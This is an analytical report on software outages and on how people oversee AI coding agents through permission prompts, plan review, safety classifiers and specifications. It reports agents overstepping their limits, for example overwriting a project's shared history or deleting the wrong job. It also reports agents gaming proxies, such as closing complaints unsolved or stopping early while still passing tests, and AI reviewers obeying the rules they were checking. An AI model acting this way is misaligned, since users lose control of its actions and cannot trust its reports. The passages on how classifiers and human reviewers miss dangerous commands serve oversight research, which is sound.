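### Cloudflare: a gradual change with a sudden effect

Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025, many of them began showing visitors error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change that staff had made to a database's permissions. Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build a file for a machine learning model that detects bots. The query was written for a database with only one visible set of tables. The change made a second set visible, so the query returned duplicate entries and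 the file became much longer.

The software that read the file accepted at most 200 entries, called features. That limit had seemed ample, since the model used about 60. When it received a file with more than 200, the software stopped working instead of rejecting the file.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, one part of the system at a time. But each new file the query produced went to the whole network within minutes, so the gradual rollout didn't limit the change's effects. It also made the cause harder to find, because the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time.

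| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.05 | Staff change the database permissions |
| 11.28 | Customers' visitors begin to see errors |
| 11.31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13.37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause and work on restoring an old one |
| 14.24 | They stop new files from going out |
| 14.30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows normally |
| 17.06 | All services work again |

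Almost all the damage came from *L* in the exposure formula, the time needed to stop the process after noticing the problem. Perfect detection would have saved only three minutes out of three hours. The company could restore an earlier version of the file, but it first had to work out what to roll back. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security systems delayed the repair by keeping staff out of the tools they needed.

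*Code Orange* also reports that Cloudflare released new versions of its programs in stages but did not stage changes to settings and data files, which reached the whole network in seconds. New versions of programs went first to the company's own employees, then to some customers on the free service, then more widely, and its systems could reverse a bad release without human help. On 5 December 2025, another unstaged change, intended to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

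CrowdStrike's analysis also stresses that the file the company sent out was configuration data, not code. Both companies had reason to send out such data quickly, because attackers constantly change their methods. But a bad data file can stop a program just as bad code can, so the amount of checking should depend on what a change can break.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release and automatic rollback to most of its internal configuration changes. A program that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also wrote rules for its code. AI reviewers check all new code against these rules and request additional human review when code breaks one. The company believes the rules would have caught the faults behind both outages before release. That is plausible, but engineers wrote the rules after studying those outages, so it is weak evidence that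 the rules will prevent future ones.

One of the reforms caused another outage on 20 February 2026. Cloudflare had made the change to help replace dangerous manual steps in the way it manages customers' internet addresses (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Faults that appear months later

Staged release can catch only faults that appear during the stages. The bank in the earlier example might release its three-second limit to 1% of customers on Monday, see no problems and extend it to everyone by Wednesday. On Friday, when salaries arrive, payments would start to fail. A larger first group would not help, because the fault depends on the date. The bank could find the fault by running the first stage through a payday, or by asking the engineer who runs the server.

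Microsoft had a much larger failure of this kind on 12 November 2026, when most users of Exchange Online, its email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The company traced the outage to a defect in a July update (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The defect had caused no visible harm for more than three months after the update began rolling out. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift*).

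According to Microsoft's final incident report (2026), planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers that day, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and its systems should have handled it. With the defect present, the servers stopped responding under the extra load.

A longer first stage might have caught the problem, but few companies would hold back an update for three months in case several ordinary events coincide. They could instead create those conditions before release by removing some servers and sending heavy traffic to the rest. This works only if someone thinks of the right combination. For faults that nobody anticipates, the remaining protection is being able to quickly find and reverse the change that caused them, even if it is months old.

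### More changes, written with AI

AI tools increase the number of changes that go through all these checks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded by revising its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to roll changes back. The firms in the British review each made about 35,000 changes in 2019, which at a failure rate of 1.6% would mean about 560 incidents per firm. If the number of changes doubled, the failure rate would have to fall to 0.8% to keep the number of incidents the same.

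There is little sign that AI has reduced the rate. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a worldwide survey from June and July 2025, in which 95% of respondents relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. About 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. Harvey's *DORA 2025* (2025) summarizes the finding as faster but often less stable delivery. A year earlier, DORA had associated AI with both slower and less stable delivery, so only speed had improved.

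These results have the same limits as DORA's work on approval boards. The passages that RedMonk (2025) quotes from the report compare people in similar circumstances and estimate what the heavier user of AI "will report", so they do not measure failures directly. Heavier users may also work on newer or less stable products, a difference the statistics may not fully correct for. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI as a warning that AI enlarges whatever problems a company already has, including weak reviews.

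Software teams also reported strain on review in an October survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). AI also creates urgency by finding security flaws that companies have to repair quickly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the resulting patches have caused outages. Companies then have to weigh the risk of a hasty patch against the risk that attackers will use the flaw during more careful testing.

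#### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in early 2026, including one that prevented customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before staff met to discuss the incidents.

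Amazon disputes this account. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, the incident shows that an AI tool can present old information as current advice to someone who never sees the source, and the outages are poor evidence about the quality of AI-written code. Amazon acknowledges that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

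Reports of Amazon's response also conflict. According to NDTV, which cites internal documents obtained by Business Insider, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the two reviews applied to every change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

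Two reviews offer little protection if both reviewers rely on the same outdated wiki page. Limiting how much of the site one change can affect would still reduce the damage if both missed a problem. Extra reviews also take reviewers' time, which AI has already made scarce. If AI had doubled the number of changes at a company, going from one review per change to two would leave reviewers with four times as many reviews as before AI.

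## Do people catch more by reviewing an agent's plan or its individual actions?

A coding agent can ask a developer to approve dozens of separate actions in an afternoon, or one plan that covers them all. People seem to take plans more seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. But these figures count refusals, and people refuse plans for many reasons besides finding a mistake. When researchers have shown people plans and actions that the researchers knew were bad, people have approved a large share of both.

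### From request to finished code

Suppose a developer wants users of a bookmark manager to be able to restore deleted bookmarks. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gave developers this task in a study of how they review plans. The agent first reads the code to find out how the program deletes, lists and searches for bookmarks. It then writes a plan to mark deleted bookmarks with a date instead of erasing them, hide them from searches, show them on a new Trash page and erase them for good after 30 days. The agent has not yet changed the program, because Claude Code's plan mode lets it read source files but not edit them, according to Anthropic's documentation. When reviewing the plan, the developer might ask for the Trash page to show how many days each bookmark has left, or point out that the plan leaves out the phone app.

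Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent starts editing files and running commands, such as one that adds a date column to the database. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before each of these actions. A developer who tires of the questions can use a keyboard shortcut to switch modes during the session, for example to one that accepts all file edits automatically. When the agent has finished, the developer can read and test the code.

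In mid-2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 experienced developers how they oversaw their agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers set limits before giving an agent any work, for example by listing things it must never delete. They drew up plans with it and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. They mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, which may be why watching seemed unnecessary. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company, so their habits may not be typical.

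### What the approval rates leave out

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve out of habit. It may be right, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of this, as it was for approval boards, because most of the actions may well have been harmless.

The rate also excludes actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or change a computer's settings. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures are stronger evidence than the 97% that people find the prompts a burden.

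The 39% needs similar care. A plan combines many decisions, and one bad decision is reason enough to send it back. Suppose users object to 3% of decisions, whether they meet them in a plan or in a permission prompt. The chance that they reject a plan containing 16 decisions is then

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

This is only an illustration, because decisions in a real plan depend on one another. But both of Anthropic's figures could occur even if users examine plans no more carefully than single actions.

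Developers may also reject a plan without having caught an error, because they have changed their mind about the feature or find the plan hard to read. Felder and colleagues sorted the 54 comments and requests that their participants made about plans in two agents' ordinary plan modes. Only seven corrected or added to what the software should do.

Users also decide when to ask for a plan. Developers told Felder and colleagues that they planned more for large features and unfamiliar systems, where there is more to disagree about, and often gave the agent small changes without a plan.

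### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic also tested people on actions with a known right answer, in a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The table below is derived from Anthropic's reported results.

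| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. In this test, at least, people were a poor backup for the classifier, because they refused only 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

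Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers' lower rate later in the session fits the research on vigilance. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

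The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Developers protecting their own code have more at stake and know better which files matter, so they might catch more, but they may also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the findings to support making the classifier the default on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from August 2026.

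Less obvious mistakes are harder for the classifier. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tried it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, which gives them an advantage over the classifier if they read the permission prompt. However, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's employees.

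Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

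Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's individual actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is reasonable if the reviewer examines a few important commands closely, rather than approving more than fifty prompts in a session.

The testers never reviewed a plan, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better with one. Reviewing a plan would not have helped with some mistakes. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A plan to find the user's job and cancel it would have looked sensible, because the possible mistake was in which job the agent picked.

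### Showing the reviewer what an action adds up to

A permission prompt may also lack the information that a careful reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that sending the file would break their rule.

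They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
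| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The volunteer must judge whether this breaks the rule. Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests with this screen than with the log, but the difference is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range was from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Neither screen worked better than the other when the violation depended on how several steps connected.

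Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's test. But they had only 12 decisions to make, and half the requests were unsafe, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer who behaved like the volunteers who used the last screen would have a 76% chance of catching it and would wrongly refuse about 142 safe requests. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about nine hours, and most people would start clicking faster long before the end.

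### Do people recognise a bad plan?

Plan review would be the better check if people could tell good plans from bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent began with sound plans for three tasks and flawed plans for the other three. One group could edit the plans, another could correct the agent's actions one at a time, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. This is close to a direct comparison of plan review with action approval.

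Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, people distrusted the flawed plans about 13% of the time, averaged across the three tasks, and the sound plans also about 13% of the time, so their distrust did not indicate which plans were flawed.

Some of their trust was reasonable. The plan for paying the credit card bill was flawed, yet the agent still got the right result in 78% of its unsupervised runs. But the currency plan never worked unless somebody edited it. It put two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, into one step, although the system could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but at most 20% of the people in either group distrusted the plan.

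The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result, for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | No human involvement | Person could edit the plan | Person could correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set weekday alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan (sound plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
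| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People could fix the currency task only by editing the plan, and the trip task only by correcting the agent's choice of itinerary. Most did neither. Editing also broke some plans that had been fine, such as those for the alarms, and made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. The averages did not differ significantly, but He and colleagues conclude that involving people helped more consistently during execution than during planning.

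That result counts against recommending that people review plans instead of actions. But each task needed only a handful of actions, so participants had little time to tire of checking them, whereas a developer might tire after 50 prompts. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. A current agent would make fewer of these mistakes, though the remaining ones might be no easier to spot.

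### Approved plans at Atlassian

Engineers at the software company Atlassian approved most of the plans that an agent called HULA offered them in their everyday work. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, studied the company's use of HULA from July to September 2024. According to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, an engineer picks a task, reviews HULA's plan and edits it if necessary, then reviews the code and submits it to colleagues for a further check.

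HULA wrote plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them (82%). It then produced code for 376 tasks. Engineers submitted the code for only 95 of these, and 56 of those changes became part of Atlassian's software. About 13% of the approved plans therefore led to the company adopting HULA's code.

The other 87% of approvals weren't necessarily mistakes, because HULA could write poor code from a good plan, and engineers could copy its code elsewhere and finish the work by hand. But approving a plan committed an engineer only to looking at the code next, so approval may have meant little more than "go on". In a survey of 109 HULA users, 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description. That figure is a share of people and the approval rate is a share of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that engineers approved some plans they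 had doubts about.

### Spending longer on a clearer plan

People might review plans better if the plans were easier to question. Most coding agents present a plan as long text in a chat. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that makes the agent list its assumptions, with the evidence for each, and its main decisions, with the alternatives it rejected. Each part of the plan ends with criteria that the finished work must meet. The reviewer can comment on any passage, and details that only the agent needs are collapsed.

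Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They stopped once they were ready to let the agent work alone. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the agent's revision time.

| Purpose of the comment or request | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
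|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Ask for an explanation or more detail | 25 | 14 |
| Restrict how the agent writes the code | 6 | 7 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Steer the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorse part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

The requests in the first two rows matter most for catching mistakes, and their combined total rose from 13 to 35. Much of the increase may come from the extra time participants spent with Waypoint, since they made about seven such requests an hour with it and six without it. The clearer layout may also have kept them reading for longer. Participants made no comments or requests in seven of the 32 sessions.

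With Waypoint, participants felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 without it). But they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and their plan, though a quiz that short could easily miss a modest gain in understanding. Still, a tool that makes people more confident without making them better informed could lead them to trust the agent too much, which review is meant to prevent.

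Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every version passed every test of the task's requirements, as did 16 versions that agents produced without a plan. Because agents passed even without a plan, the tests could not reveal any benefit from reviewing the plans. The tests also covered only part of the work, so one agent passed even though it stopped early and left out the planned changes to the website and phone app.

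A better measure is whether people got what they asked for. Felder and colleagues traced 51 of the participants' requests from the accepted plans into the finished work. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 without it, so approval did not guarantee that an agent would follow the plan. One fulfilled request was for the Trash page to show how many days remained before each bookmark disappeared. Nobody had planted errors in the plans, so the study cannot give a catch rate for either method.

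### When plan review becomes routine

Plan review has an advantage over action approval, but a narrower one than 39% against 3% suggests. A developer reading a plan could spot that nobody has thought about the phone app. The same developer would probably miss this when approving file edits one at a time, just as a clerk reading the flu letters would not notice that the register was out of date. The advantage mostly disappears for dangerous commands, because a plan rarely lists every command. There is also no good evidence that people find a larger share of the errors in plans than in actions.

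Even this advantage depends on people reading the plan. Of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed before building Waypoint, six skimmed plans, limited how long they spent on them or simply accepted them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One would read no more than a page before accepting a plan, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour.

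Frequent requests also wear people down. One developer said that after an agent had asked for confirmation many times, they got into the habit of hitting "Enter, Enter, Enter" and stopped discussing the plan with it. Plans come less often than permission prompts, but they will come more often as agents get faster. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo described merged 3.5 changes per engineer per day. At 18 minutes each, reviewing a plan for every change would take an engineer about an hour a day. Twenty changes would take six hours, which would give the engineer a strong reason to skim.

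Some reviewers approve because they don't know enough to object. One developer described a plan that could not work because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. A reviewer who had never seen that page would have had no reason to question the plan. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that when an agent used an unfamiliar library, they usually had to trust it. Spending more time on the plan won't help in such cases unless the reviewer also consults the other team or someone who knows the library.

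People also review less carefully when they expect another check to catch what they miss. Some of the developers who accepted plans they didn't understand expected to inspect the result later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, then read the resulting code line by line. Others do the reverse. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, so they could check it instead of the code. Another of Felder and colleagues' interviewees barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the design in the plan. Either habit can work for someone who does both reviews. But if the developer who spent less than five minutes on the plan reviewed only the plan, and the one who barely reviewed code reviewed only the code, neither would get much scrutiny.

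## How can a specification be checked before anything runs?

A developer can read an agent's plan carefully and still approve a bad one, because the mistake may be a missing fact or a word that the developer and the agent interpret differently. Besides reading a specification, people can try it on examples, compare it with an outside source or run it on a few cases. For some software, they can also prove that the program satisfies the specification.

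### Five kinds of mistake

Suppose an online shop has an agent answer complaints about late parcels. Its instructions are to refund the delivery charge if a parcel took more than five days, and to close each complaint within an hour. A separate AI model picks out these complaints from incoming messages.

| Kind of mistake | What goes wrong | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The shop means five working days, but the agent counts weekends | Work out the answer for a parcel posted on Thursday that arrives the next Wednesday |
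| Omission | Nobody wrote down what to do about parcels that never arrive | Ask the agent what else it needs to know, or ask someone who has answered such complaints |
| Expired fact | The courier now promises three days | Compare the instructions with the courier's current contract |
| Proxy that misses the real aim | The agent closes difficult complaints without solving them, to meet the one-hour limit | Run a small trial and have someone read the replies |
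| Model that fails on untested cases | Engineers tested the sorting model only on emails, and it misreads short chat messages | Try it on chat messages |

Someone who reads only the instructions may spot the ambiguity, and perhaps the omission, but can't spot the courier's new promise, because it is in a contract they haven't opened.

A small omission from a specification can have a large effect. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that scores AI models on a test. If the requirements leave out how to score unanswered questions, the programmer's choice can reverse the models' ranking.

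### What reviewers notice in agents' instructions

Developers use files such as AGENTS.md to give coding agents standing instructions, like which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. One careless line in such a file can change how an agent works across a whole project, and no test suite can check whether the line is true or necessary.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes that involved such files, from 2,246 popular software projects. In 71.9% of them, neither a person nor an AI reviewer made a substantive comment on the instructions. Most of the changes also included other files, usually code, and in a third of all the changes reviewers commented on something else and ignored the instructions. The true share without review is probably higher, because the sample included only changes that had at least one comment from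 someone other than the author.

Human and AI reviewers raised different problems when they did comment on the instructions. The table shows each problem's share of each group's comments.

| Problem | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule or file should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
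| The content conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

In one project, a person pointed out that the instructions referred to a folder that had never existed. In another, a person noticed that a warning no longer applied because the team had changed its tools. Both knew something about their project that the file did not contain.

These shares reflect what reviewers chose to mention, which may differ from what they could have found. Yang and colleagues therefore ran three AI reviewers on 446 of the changes, in which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns. Each AI reviewer found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they found 6.9%. On a comparable test with ordinary code, single AI tools found 20% to 32%.

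The test was hard because an AI reviewer got credit only for raising the same concern as the person, not for finding a real problem that the person had missed. A second human reviewer would probably also miss many of the first one's concerns. The researchers used each product's general review command, and almost a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that did not discuss the instructions. A request aimed at the instructions, or a newer model, might do better. But many of the missed concerns mattered, since developers acted on 71% of those that all three AI reviewers missed and whose outcome was recorded.

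One AI reviewer praised an instruction file for directing agents away from an old folder that did not exist. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors like this occur because an AI reviewer loads the file as part of its own instructions, and in several cases it obeyed the rules it was supposed to be checking.

### Examples, questions and trial runs

Writing a concrete example forces people to settle what a rule means. The parcel posted on Thursday takes six days if the shop counts weekends and four if it does not, so whoever writes down the correct refund has to decide which applies. An acceptance test states such an example as an input and an expected result, so that a machine can run it. The most useful examples are near the edge of a rule, such as a parcel that takes exactly five days or one delayed by a public holiday.

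Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to working software, each of which broke a documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed. One kind of change replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning, so the program still produced a score, but the score meant something else. The 500 cases show that passing a project's tests is weak evidence that the software matches its documentation. They don't show how often tests miss such changes, because the researchers deliberately chose changes that the tests would miss.

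Clarifying questions can find gaps in a specification before the agent fills them with guesses. A question is worth asking if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of answering. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of guessing wrongly, and a wrong guess takes an hour to fix. Answering the question takes one minute and saves three on average. If the agent will apply the answer to 2,000 parcels, a wrong guess does far more harm, so even an unlikely misunderstanding may justify a question.

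An agent's questions are a limited check because it asks only about things it has reason to doubt. "Five days" is clear, so an agent is unlikely to ask whether the courier has changed it. An essay from O'Reilly recommends having the agent draft a short specification that lists its assumptions, edge cases and open questions, and marks which claims still need human judgment. A person can then correct a wrong assumption even if the agent had no reason to ask about it. People may approve a long list as hurriedly as they approve a long series of permission prompts, so the agent should start with the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong.

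In a trial run, the shop could have the agent draft replies to 30 old complaints without sending them. An experienced clerk would then compare each draft with the reply they would have written. People often recognise a bad answer even when they could not have stated in advance the rule it breaks, so a trial can reveal omissions and bad proxies that questions miss. Unlike a staged release, a trial puts no customers at risk.

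The clerk should choose some of the cases deliberately. If one complaint in 100 concerns a lost parcel, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including one. If the complaints date from before the courier's new contract, the clerk might also approve replies based on the five-day rule because it was correct at the time.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

Coding agents often write both a program and its tests. Suppose the agent at the shop assumes that the five days include weekends. It writes a program that refunds the customer whose parcel took from Thursday to Wednesday, then a test that checks for the refund. The test passes, but this shows only that the program matches the agent's misunderstanding.

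Having one agent write the code and another write the tests can reveal an ambiguous rule. If the two agents read the rule differently, the test fails and somebody finds out that the rule is unclear. However, agents built on similar models may misread it in the same way.

A second agent that reads the same instructions won't catch the expired fact, because it will also base its tests on "five days" and the program will pass them. CrowdStrike's validator had the same weakness. Whoever writes the tests has to start from the contract to catch the courier's change.

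Faulty tests can also make an agent reject good work. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied agents told to write a test reproducing a bug before fixing it. In some runs the agent wrote a wrong test, then kept changing its repair to try to pass it. Without those instructions, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers caution that the models may have remembered some of the answers from their training.

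### A second reader with a second source

A second reader helps most when working from different information. At the shop, one person could use the courier's contract to write down what should happen in each of ten cases, without seeing the agent's instructions. A colleague would then compare these answers with the agent's. Each disagreement points to a mistake in the instructions, the contract or somebody's reading of them, and people have to find out which.

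O'Reilly suggests a version that takes less work, in which a second agent searches the draft specification for contradictions, vague terms, failures it doesn't cover, and ways to meet the written criteria while defeating their purpose. This could expose the problem with the one-hour limit, because closing every complaint immediately is an obvious way to meet it. But the second agent can't discover the new delivery promise unless it has access to the contract or another current source.

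Two documents may also be less independent than they look. If someone copied the shop's public refund page from the agent's instructions, the two will agree even when both are wrong. The reader needs to know where the information in each document came from before counting their agreement as evidence.

### Expiry dates

An outdated fact is hard to notice because its text doesn't change when it stops being true. One remedy is to store each important fact with its source, the date it was last checked and a date after which the machine may no longer use it. An expiry date would have forced someone to recheck an entry like the one for the school in Minab, even if nobody suspected it was wrong.

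How long a record should be relied on before it is rechecked depends on how quickly the fact changes. If 2% of the patients at a medical practice move house each month, about 38% of the addresses (1 − 0.98²⁴) will be wrong after two years. Rechecking every three months would keep the share below 6%, but checking 2,000 addresses at a minute each would take about 33 hours every quarter. The practice would do better to have software compare its list with another register and send only the conflicts to a clerk.

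Expiry dates can fail too. If the software only displays a warning when a date passes, staff may get used to ignoring it. If the software stops working instead, a busy manager may extend the date without checking anything. Recording who checked the fact, and against which source, makes such renewals easier to spot. A patient can also move the day after a check, so an expiry date limits how long an error lasts but doesn't prevent it.

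In the instruction-file study, two AI reviewers told developers to update a file because Java 25 was the latest version of the programming language with long-term support. Yang and colleagues counted this claim as made up, since a person had confirmed that Java 21 was correct. But Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the reviewers may have been judging an old file by newer facts. With a date beside the version number, a reader could have seen which answer applied.

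Whole passages of a specification can also become outdated. O'Reilly warns that old design documents, plans and examples pile up in the material an agent reads, until the agent can't tell which are still instructions. The essay recommends deleting descriptions that merely repeat what the finished code does, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety limits and agreements with outsiders. This recommendation is based on professional judgement, and the essay reports no experiment testing it.

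### When a poor plan is worse than none

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the plan is incomplete. They analysed 21,120 runs in which agents built on four AI models tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the repair. In other runs, the researchers removed the plan, left out one step, added a step, changed the order or repeated the plan every five steps.

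All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but leaving a single step out of the plan generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. One reason may be that agents treat a missing step as an instruction to skip it. With no plan, two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, still tried to reproduce some of the bugs first, but they did so less consistently when given a plan without that step.

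Some models did worse when the researchers added sensible steps to the plan, such as running the project's existing tests before starting. Repeating the standard plan improved results for all four models.

Leaving the final check out of the plan hurt DeepSeek-V3 only a little but made GPT-5 mini do much worse. DeepSeek-R1's poor results without the reproduction step came partly from badly formatted commands, which ended many runs early. All four models are well behind the best current ones.

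The study supports looking for missing steps when reviewing a plan. But no person reviewed the plans in the study, so it can't show how often people approve plans that are worse than having no plan. Those plans were also general routines for fixing bugs, and a plan for a particular feature might fail in other ways, for example by naming the wrong database.

### A safety specification for a team of agents

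Mistakes in a specification can spread further when several agents share the work. An agent that receives another's output usually treats it as correct, so it may build on a misunderstanding that a person would have questioned. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of such teams into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written safety specification helps. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

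No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the cost would be (27 × $4,000) + (73 × $500) = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers made the goals incompatible on purpose, to see which one the agents would sacrifice. In ordinary work this would be an error in the specification, and a person with past patient records could find it with the same calculation before any agent started.

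Teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap ranged from about one percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 59 for Mythos Preview. The researchers then tried several remedies. One was a safety specification written by the manager, and another was a safety lead, a coding agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

| Change to the team | Estimated rise in sepsis cases caught |
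|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 percentage points |
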